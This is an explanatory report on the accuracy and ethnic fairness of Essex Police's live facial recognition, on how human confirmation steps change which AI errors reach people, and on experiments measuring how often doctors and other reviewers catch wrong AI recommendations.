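The two tests also seemed to give different results on fairness. In the Cambridge study, the rate of correct identification was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for white people, a statistically significant difference. In the laboratory's test at threshold 55, the rates were 90.8% for Black volunteers and 87.6% for white volunteers, and the variation between ethnic groups was not significant.

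The results are closer than they appear, because when a system recognises nearly everyone, there is little room for a large gap in percentage points. A ten-point gap at around 50%, such as 55% against 45%, gives an odds ratio of about 1.5, and the laboratory's gap gives 1.4. The laboratory's data are compatible with anything from a one-point advantage for white volunteers to a seven-point advantage for Black volunteers. The gap was not statistically significant, so the test could not rule out equal performance, but it did not show equal performance either.

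The method of analysis may also have contributed. The laboratory calculated a rate for each volunteer and compared the averages, so ten walks by one person counted as one data point. Treating each walk as a separate data point would make statistical significance easier to reach.

Bland told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that an offender who passes the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black, and that this deserves further investigation. This unfairness is unusual because the software works better for the group at a disadvantage. But the difference still matters if the police tend to catch only one of two equally wanted people who walk past.

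False alerts are a more familiar worry, but the numbers are tiny. Four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although Black people made up about a quarter of the sample. If each false alert were independent, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That assumption is risky because, as the laboratory's test shows, one person can cause most of the false alerts. The Cambridge report calls the finding suggestive rather than conclusive, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*.

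The laboratory found clearer evidence of differences between ethnic groups at lower thresholds. At a threshold of 50, with the 180,000-image list, the false positive identification rate was 1.71% for Black volunteers, 0.20% for Asian volunteers and zero for white volunteers. Differences at thresholds of 50 and below were statistically significant.

### The pause and the return to 55

Essex Police stopped using the system on 26 August 2025. In the force's documents, Jennings writes that it paused after three false alerts in nine days, and also to respond to the Cambridge findings. The force's public account mentions only the Cambridge findings. A later news report attributes the pause to an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, but the audit took place in November, after the pause had begun.

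During the pause, Corsight adjusted its software to reduce the difference between ethnic groups, and Essex Police tightened the settings. The software now waits until a passer-by's face is at least 60 pixels across, up from 50, and rejects watchlist photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. These changes should prevent some false alerts, but the larger minimum for passers-by might also cause more misses. The results of both planted tests may therefore not apply to the current system.

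The Cambridge team had recommended a lower threshold. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised against setting it above 55, or below 50 without an exceptional need. He said a threshold of 51 would increase identifications by 1.7%, but that this was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

That second figure fits the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000, but Essex Police's lists average about 2,000. At that size, the laboratory's scaling rule gives an increase of about 0.003 percentage points, or one extra false alert for about every 39,000 passers-by. For a list of 1,800, the laboratory rated thresholds of 45 and 50 as equitable, because even the group with the most false alerts would stay below the limit of 1 in 1,000 suggested in national police guidance. The case for staying at 55 is therefore weaker than the advice suggests, although the expected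 gain from moving to 51 is also small.

Deployments resumed in April 2026, with the threshold still at 55.

### No false matches in 353,000 faces

Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays the company's account of the first 22 deployments after the pause. The cameras scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts. Officers intervened 143 times and made 57 arrests, and the police recorded no false matches.

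This is good evidence that few of the alerts were wrong. If officers correctly identified all 143 people, the true error rate among such alerts is unlikely to exceed about 2%. In London, by contrast, most of the people officers stopped were the wrong ones. There were also fewer false alerts than the laboratory's test would predict, since its rate of 1 in 57,000 implies about six in 353,000 faces. The stricter settings or the weak basis of the laboratory's estimate could explain the difference. The mix of people may matter too, as 28% of the laboratory's volunteers were Black, probably a much larger share than on an Essex high street.

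The other 30 alerts did not lead to an intervention. Essex Police distinguishes a "true alert", where the two images show the same person, from a "confirmed true alert", where an officer has spoken to the person and established that the match was right. Without an intervention, those 30 alerts could have been checked only by comparing the images.

Essex Police lists 16 deployments individually on its website, and one entry shows no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention. Officers may have approached the wrong passer-by after a correct alert, or somebody may have entered a false alert in the wrong column. The website also gives a total of 108,000 faces for the 76 deployments before the pause, while Jennings gives 2,586,230. The lower figure cannot be right, because the first 38 deployments alone involved 383,356 match attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal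 impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. With four recorded false alerts, the apparent false alert rate is 24 times as high using the lower total as using the higher one.

Even a perfect record of alerts would not show how many wanted people the system missed. If all 173 alerts were correct, the system would have missed about 21 wanted people at the 89% identification rate from the laboratory's test, but about 168 at the 50.7% rate from Chelmsford.

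Corsight also says that Essex Police could not have made the same 143 interventions with its previous methods. The police might have found some of those people later by other means, and the count does not show how many.

### How volunteers differ from wanted people

A planted test measures how well the system recognises the planted people, and the laboratory's volunteers were easier to recognise than many wanted people would be. Staff told them to walk normally and not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. They could wear hats and sunglasses, and several did, but nobody asked them to hide their faces. The laboratory acknowledges that some people in a real crowd avoid showing their faces, deliberately or not, but says it wanted to measure accuracy for the faces the software processes.

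Someone wanted by the police, however, can avoid the cameras. Essex Police announces its deployments in advance and puts up signs, and people may lawfully walk another way. Anyone who does so is not counted in the denominator of either rate, so the 89% does not estimate the share of wanted people in a town centre whom the cameras will find. It is unclear how much evasion lowers that share, since many people on a watchlist may not know they are on it or may not notice the van.

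The photographs also differed. Each volunteer posed on the day of the test, facing the camera in even light, while police may have only an old custody photograph or a family snapshot. Jennings notes that the risk of a missed match rises for children when the police photograph is more than five years old.

Poor photographs can cause false alerts too, and the laboratory's test was not designed to reveal this. On 26 August 2025, the Essex system matched a passer-by to a missing child with a score of 75, although no false alert in the laboratory's test had scored above 61. The child's photograph showed a side profile. On its website, Essex Police blames poor-quality images for all four of its false alerts before the pause. But Jennings describes the child's image file as well above the recommended size, so raising the minimum resolution would not necessarily have excluded it.

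Organisers can reduce some of these gaps by putting volunteers' old photographs on the watchlist, or by asking some volunteers to wear a cap, look at a phone or try to avoid being recognised. They could report a separate rate for each group instead of one average. Repeating the test in the force's own streets, at different times of year and after each software update, would show whether the result still holds.

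The laboratory's test ran the software on recordings and also explicitly excluded the operator's check, so its false positive identification rate describes alerts, not people stopped. Volunteers without badges could help measure that check too, if the software alerted officers to them during a live deployment and the officers did not know who they were.

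## How confirmation before action changes the errors that reach people

Essex Police acts on a facial recognition alert only after an operator has compared the two images and an officer has decided to approach the person. A confirmation step like this stops some of the AI's mistakes but not all of them, and it adds new ones when reviewers reject correct flags.

### The rules of a confirmation step

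A rule that nobody may act without approval leaves a lot undecided, including what the reviewer sees. A doctor who has the scan and the patient's history can judge the case, but one who sees only the AI's verdict has little to go on except a general opinion of the AI. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests that when a decision is not urgent, reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's, which makes automation bias easier to detect.

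The reviewer may be able to approve, reject or ask for more information, such as a second scan. The EDPS notes that organisations may also want an explanation for each rejection. These explanations can help them improve the system, but if approval takes only a click, having to write one gives a busy reviewer a reason to approve. Reviewers may also be unable to use their formal authority freely. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to decide how much support job seekers should get. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

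Organisers also need a rule for cases where nobody responds in time. The system can act anyway, drop the case or pass it to someone else.

A useful record of the confirmation step includes the AI's output, what the reviewer saw, what they decided and how long they took. The approval rate alone is hard to interpret. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have rejected exactly the wrong recommendations, or they may have accepted many wrong ones and rejected some that were right.

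Finally, organisers must decide which cases people review, and when.

| Arrangement | What people review | AI errors it can stop before anyone acts |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming flags only | Each flag | False alarms |
| Confirming every recommendation | Every case, flagged or not | False alarms and misses |
| Requiring two people | Each flag, twice | False alarms, including some that one person would approve |
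| Reviewing after the action | Some or all completed actions | None |

### The effect on the 650 flags

In the running example, the AI correctly flags 160 of the 200 people with the condition and wrongly flags 490 people without it. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of the correct flags and rejects 80% of the wrong ones (the catch rate). The last column gives the results for a reviewer with a catch rate of 40%.

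| | No confirmation | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 160 | 152 | 152 |
| Wrong actions | 490 | 98 | 294 |
| People with the condition who are missed | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| Share of actions that are correct | 25% | 61% | 34% |

The first reviewer prevents 392 wrong actions at the price of eight more misses. The second prevents only 196 at the same price, and about two-thirds of the remaining actions are still wrong. In general:

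wrong actions = false alarms × (1 − catch rate)

correct actions = correct flags × approval rate

total misses = AI's misses + correct flags × (1 − approval rate)

The approval rate here is the share of correct flags that the reviewer approves. It matters as much as the catch rate, because a reviewer who rejects every flag has a perfect catch rate but also rejects every correct flag. Stricter reviewers usually catch more false alarms but reject more correct flags.

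The same formulas give the accuracy of the AI and the reviewer together:

combined sensitivity = AI's sensitivity × approval rate

combined specificity = 1 − (1 − AI's specificity) × (1 − catch rate)

With the first reviewer, specificity rises from 95% to 99%, but sensitivity falls from 80% to 76%. A reviewer who sees only flags cannot raise sensitivity above 80%, because they can at most approve every correct flag.

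What the system does with unanswered flags can change these results considerably. Suppose the first reviewer is too busy to look at a random fifth of the flags, on average 32 correct ones and 98 false alarms. If the system drops unanswered flags, there will be 78 wrong actions and 78 misses. If it acts on them, there will be 176 wrong actions and 46 misses.

### Cases the AI did not flag

A flagging system can also make people less watchful. *Automation*, Skitka's report on research funded by NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task. Half had an automated aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce six of the 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid still improved performance overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared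 with 84 without it. Staff who used to examine every case may similarly pay less attention to the unflagged ones once their formal task is to confirm flags.

A reviewer who has to confirm every recommendation can catch some of the cases the AI missed. Suppose the first reviewer also examines the 9,350 unflagged cases, finds half of the 40 misses and wrongly marks 1% of the 9,310 healthy people. Correct actions rise from 152 to 172, but wrong actions rise from 98 to 191. The reviewer examines almost 470 extra cases for each additional person found.

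Real reviewers may add far more false alarms than that. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. They could see the marks made by the first reader, which was either an AI or another radiologist. Each second reader's assessment of one breast counted as one reading. The first reader had missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second readers found it in 20 of them. But they also raised false alarms in 55 of the 998 readings that the first reader had correctly cleared.

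At those rates, a reviewer in the running example would catch about 15 of the AI's 40 misses and add more than 500 wrong actions. Eighty-five of the 220 women had cancer, so the radiologists may have marked suspicious areas more readily than they would in ordinary screening. Even so, a small error rate among thousands of healthy people can outweigh the benefit of catching more cancers.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, under two kinds of review. Reviewers either checked only the cases an AI flagged or also gave some unflagged cases an ordinary review. The results of checking only flagged cases depended on how many errors the AI detected. When it detected every error an AI could find, 21 jurisdictions met the programme's target with the flags-only review and 27 with the combined one. When it detected fewer,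 the numbers were 17 and 25.

The combined review was more sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 24 jurisdictions met the target. A flagged case received no ordinary review afterwards, so an error that survived the first check stayed in place.

### When the AI and the reviewer fail on the same cases

The effect of confirmation can be estimated by multiplying the AI's error rate by the reviewer's only if the reviewer is no more likely to err on the AI's false alarms than on any other healthy person. The AI wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 healthy people. If the reviewer, working alone, also gets 5% of healthy people wrong, then under that assumption both should be wrong about 0.25% of them, or about 25 people.

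Suppose instead that 980 of the healthy people have scans that are hard to interpret. The AI and the reviewer each misread 41% of the hard scans and 1% of the others, so each still has an overall error rate of 5%.

| | Healthy people | AI's false alarms | False alarms the reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy scans | 8,820 | 88 | 1 |
| Hard scans | 980 | 402 | 165 |
| Total | 9,800 | 490 | 166 |

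Confirmation now leaves 166 wrong actions, nearly seven times the estimate. The reviewer is right about 95% of healthy people but catches only 66% of the false alarms, because most of the false alarms are hard scans. The correct formula uses a conditional probability:

P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given that the AI is wrong)

Neither the AI nor the reviewer influenced the other in this example. If the reviewer also tends to defer to the AI, even more false alarms will get through. Studies of how people and AI systems work together often make the simpler assumption that the two judgements are independent once the true condition is known. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) makes this assumption, but calls it an idealised setting that may not match many real deployments.

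Software engineers encountered this problem in a 1986 experiment, described in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026). They ran a million tests on each of 27 separately developed versions of a program, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A 1985 theoretical paper had already explained that this is to be expected when some inputs are harder than others.

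In the mammography study by Sossavi and colleagues, first readers missed 52 cancers in 368 readings of breasts with cancer, and second readers missed 45. If these errors had been independent, both readers would have missed the same cancer in about six readings. They did so in 32, five times as many. Some of those cancers were probably hard for anyone to see, but the absence of a mark may also have reassured the second readers. The data combine AI and human first readers, so the result does not measure the overlap between AI and human errors separately.

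Other evidence suggests that the overlap between the cancers radiologists miss and those AI misses is only partial. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had overlooked at an earlier screening. The models detected 83% and 80% of them, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that had been found at screening. The overlooked cancers were therefore somewhat harder for the AI too, but it still found most of them. The study counted a cancer as overlooked only if experts could see it on the earlier images in hindsight, which excludes the cancers that radiologists and AI are both most likely to miss.

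*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the humans missed. The AI and the humans therefore seem to have somewhat different weaknesses. But a study of disagreements cannot show how many cancers both missed.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that, before adopting an AI, each hospital measure how often its clinicians and the AI are wrong on the same cases. Clinicians would record their diagnoses without seeing the AI's output, the AI would assess the same cases, and an independent reference standard would show when each was wrong. In an invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the hospital finds that both are wrong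 in 1.5%. The clinicians are therefore wrong in 20% of the cases where the AI is wrong, about twice their overall rate.

Such an audit needs many cases. One rule could be to reject an AI unless the hospital can be confident that shared errors are less than 1.2 times as common as independence predicts. By the same paper's calculation, an AI and clinicians with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The audit's result also applies only to clinicians who haven't seen the AI's output.

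A reviewer who has information the AI lacked is more likely to catch its mistakes. The Essex operator looks at the same two photographs as the software and may be fooled by the same resemblance, but the officer on the street can ask for identity documents.

### Requiring two people

The EDPS describes two ways to have a second person check a decision. In the sequential version, the second person reviews the first one's decision. In the parallel version, both judge the case at the same time without knowing each other's answer, so neither can influence the other.

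Suppose two reviewers must both approve each flag in the running example, and each approves 95% of correct flags and catches 80% of false alarms. If their errors are independent, wrong actions fall from 98 with one reviewer to about 20 with two. Correct actions fall from 152 to 144, and total misses rise to 56. But if the second reviewer catches only 40% of the false alarms that the first let through, 59 wrong actions remain. This could happen because those cases are hard or because the first reviewer has already approved them.

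Hospitals have long double-checked medicines, with modest results. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one check and 2.12 with two. The second check therefore reduced errors by 29%, preventing one for about every 1,160 medications. If it had caught 80% of the errors missed by the first check, the rate would have fallen to about 0.6 per 1,000.

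*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a later systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies had not defined or examined how independent the nurses' checks were. The practice ranges from separate verification to confirming what a colleague has just said (*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*), so two signatures can reflect only one nurse's judgement.

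### The cost of waiting for approval

Confirmation takes time, and some correct actions lose much of their value if they come late. Confirmation reduces the total harm if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it adds:

harm prevented = wrong actions prevented × harm of a wrong action

harm added = correct actions delayed × harm of the delay + correct flags rejected × harm of not acting

Confirmation also takes the reviewer's time, which the next table leaves out. The table applies the comparison to the reviewer with an 80% catch rate, who prevents 392 wrong actions, delays 152 correct ones and rejects eight correct flags. The harm scores are invented, and an unnecessary scan counts as 1.

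| Action after a flag | Harm of a wrong action | Harm of the delay | Harm of not acting | Harm prevented | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 3,920 | 815 |
| Second scan | 1 | 0 | 100 | 392 | 800 |
| Emergency team | 1 | 20 | 100 | 392 | 3,840 |

Confirmation is clearly worthwhile before surgery, where a mistake is serious and usually impossible to undo. Before a second scan, it does more harm than good, even though the wait is harmless, because wrongly rejecting eight patients outweighs avoiding 392 unnecessary scans. It would do more good than harm if the reviewer approved more than about 97.6% of correct flags.

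The last row represents an AI that watches heart monitors for cardiac arrest. A false alarm takes a team away from other work for a few minutes, but even a short wait for approval could be fatal. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would prevent 490 units of harm but add 3,200 through delay. It makes more sense to send the team at once and have them check the patient before giving an electric shock. Other systems can also take harmless or reversible steps immediately and require approval for the rest.

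Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a similar method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method compares their rates of misses and false alarms, weighted by the harms and benefits of each outcome and by how common failures are. People may disagree about the weights, especially when false alarms harm one group and misses harm another. But often any reasonable weights give the same result, as they probably do for cardiac arrest.

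Reviewing decisions after the action avoids the delay, but every wrong action happens first. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and checks a random 10% of the 650 actions will find about 39 of the 490 wrong ones. The EDPS notes that errors in unsampled cases may go unnoticed, and recommends more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Later review works best when mistakes are easy to reverse and do little harm in the meantime. A benefits office can repay money it wrongly withheld, but the family may have missed the rent by then. Utah's AI prescription pilot relies partly on later review.

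### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures proportionate to the risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

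The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception therefore covers some of the uses in which a wrong match could do the most harm, though it depends on a legal judgement about proportionality and is not automatic. (Essex Police is outside the EU, so the Act does not govern its deployments.)

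Recital 73, which explains the reasons for the rule, allows the system's operator to be one of the two people. It also states that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatic logging of the two verifications by the system may be enough. Neither the article nor the recital specifies whether the second person may see the first one's verdict, which could make a large difference, as the example of two reviewers shows.

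*Article 12* requires the logs for these biometric systems to record at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list does not include searches that produced no match, so a log that meets only the minimum can't be used to count missed matches. It also does not expressly include each verifier's verdict, which is needed to work out how often verifiers rejected a match.

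None of these requirements applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems intended for public authorities comply.

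The EDPS paper gives more detail on what makes oversight work, though it does not interpret the law. It adopts four conditions from earlier research: reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. It also calls for enough time for review and for training that includes examples of the system's failures.

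Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why intentions are on the list. From 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and, in theory, could override them. But according to the EDPS, managers valued the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review. A log of such a process could contain a human approval for every notice, and Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate that would distinguish those approvals from careful ones.

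## How often people catch a wrong AI recommendation

The previous section's examples used invented catch rates of 80% and 40%. Experiments that measure how people respond to wrong advice have mostly found rates between about 20% and 75%. The rate depends on the task, who does the checking and how the AI presents its answer, so there is no standard figure for a new system.

### Measuring a catch rate

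To measure a catch rate, researchers need recommendations they know to be wrong. They can use an AI's real mistakes on cases with a reference answer, or write plausible wrong advice themselves. They mix these with correct recommendations and count how many of the wrong ones people reject. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, for example, participants read 24 chest X-rays with advice that was wrong in six cases, and they weren't told how often it would be wrong.

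Researchers also need to know how people decide without the AI. Suppose 100 doctors see a wrong diagnosis from an AI and 40 of them adopt it, so the catch rate is 60%. If 25 of 100 similar doctors make the same mistake without seeing the AI's answer, the advice caused only about 15 of the 40 errors. A doctor can also reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and choose a different wrong one, so a caught error does not always lead to a correct decision.

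Psychologists call it a commission error when someone accepts a false alarm, and an omission error when someone overlooks a problem because the AI did not flag it. Most recent experiments show people a wrong answer and so measure something close to commission errors. The evidence on omission errors is older and includes Skitka's flying experiment. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which wrong prompts from cancer detection software led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided.

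### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

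| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Both columns show ratings made with a suggestion, so the gap between them combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

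People may follow wrong advice from a person as well as from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it had the AI label.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined the broader question of whether people and AI do better together than separately. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Later medical trials have not clearly overturned this finding. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with AI help in a 2026 randomised trial made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but they were not clearly better than the AI alone.

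### Doctors using language models

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions using CORA, a program that answers medical questions and cites guidelines and textbooks. For each question, they first chose an answer unaided, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

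The wrong advice consisted of CORA's own mistakes, which affected one decision in eight. The published counts imply these results:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right before seeing it | Doctor right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| Total | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

CORA raised the doctors' overall accuracy by 12 percentage points, but its wrong answers lowered their accuracy on those cases from 52% to 34%. The average improved because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

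The same results can look reassuring or worrying depending on the denominator. Doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions (3%). But in the 48 decisions where the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 17 times (35%).

Doctors were more likely to keep their own right answer when they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong one. They kept it in 23 of 25 such cases, but in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA. These groups are small, and a doctor who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been quicker to see support for it. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some doctors might have changed their answers even without seeing CORA's.

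In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and asked each radiologist to diagnose the same 20 published cases, which included CT or MRI scans. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

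| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's errors in 20 cases | Change in accuracy compared with no AI (percentage points) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 5 | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 7 | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

For the list of five diagnoses, the errors and the last column refer to the top diagnosis. The ranges in that column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

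The catch rate was about 70% or slightly higher in two groups, but only 20% to 37% among radiologists who saw a list of five possibilities. Such a list may look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. However, GPT-4 made different numbers of errors in each format, so the groups did not have the same mistakes to catch.

Spitzer and colleagues credit the step-by-step reasoning with helping radiologists recognise errors. Radiologists who saw it rejected wrong answers much more often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Some of the gain must have come from elsewhere, for example from GPT-4 making fewer errors in this format. Among cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

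*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

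If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors with the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

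### Errors in drafts

Doctors also review text that AI writes for them, such as replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed draft replies to 18 messages. Four drafts contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions.

*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to adequately correct the errors in AI-drafted patient messages, which implies a catch rate of about 25% to 35%. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

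Human checking can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites research in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that doctors who dictated a note can compare the text with what they remember saying. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

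### What changes the catch rate

Experienced people seem to catch more errors, but partly because they accept less advice of any kind. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies. Two found that experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. Five of ten studies found that experts agreed with the AI less often in general, and the other five found no clear relationship.

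*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* illustrates that doctors can be sceptical of an AI without being good at judging when it is wrong. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, professors accepted its answer 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior trainees and 80% for junior ones. But when professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases.

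Time pressure can make people rely more on an AI without making them accept its errors more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. With the AI, the experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one about 7% of the time. They did this no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

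Jackson and colleagues found one study in which time limits made doctors less accurate on their own, but AI help restored their accuracy to that of colleagues without time limits. A busy reviewer may therefore be worse at checking the AI and also need its help more.

Thirteen studies in the same review measured how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice. *AI Consilium* describes another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased advice made doctors less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

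These results make sense if an explanation helps only when the reader can check it against something else. A citation to the relevant guideline allows that check, but one that merely mentions the right disease can make a wrong answer look well supported.

Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that showed doctors the AI's level of certainty. In one, diagnostic performance improved overall but fell when the displayed certainty was high.

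A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used other AI models to warn doctors about unreliable recommendations. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

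The other models may have been unusually good at detecting these errors because the researchers had inserted them. If several models make the same mistake on a real case, the light could be green even though the answer is wrong.

People who record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer might be harder to mislead. Ben Green, whose critique of human oversight appears below, cites experiments in which this improved decisions. But Jackson and colleagues found only one study of the question, and in it doctors performed better when they saw the AI's advice before making their own assessment.

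A doctor who has already chosen an answer may resist correct advice as well as wrong advice. Recording an answer first also does not prevent automation bias. The doctors who used CORA did so and still gave up 35% of their correct answers when CORA wrongly disagreed.

### Why a more accurate AI can be harder to check

None of the experiments above tested whether people catch fewer errors when errors are rarer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of a problem among many normal cases. Rarity matters in such a task, as simple arithmetic shows.

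Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones suspicious. The reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations from each of two AI systems.

| | AI wrong in 25% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 250 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations that look suspicious | 150 | 12 |
| Right recommendations that look suspicious | 75 | 98 |
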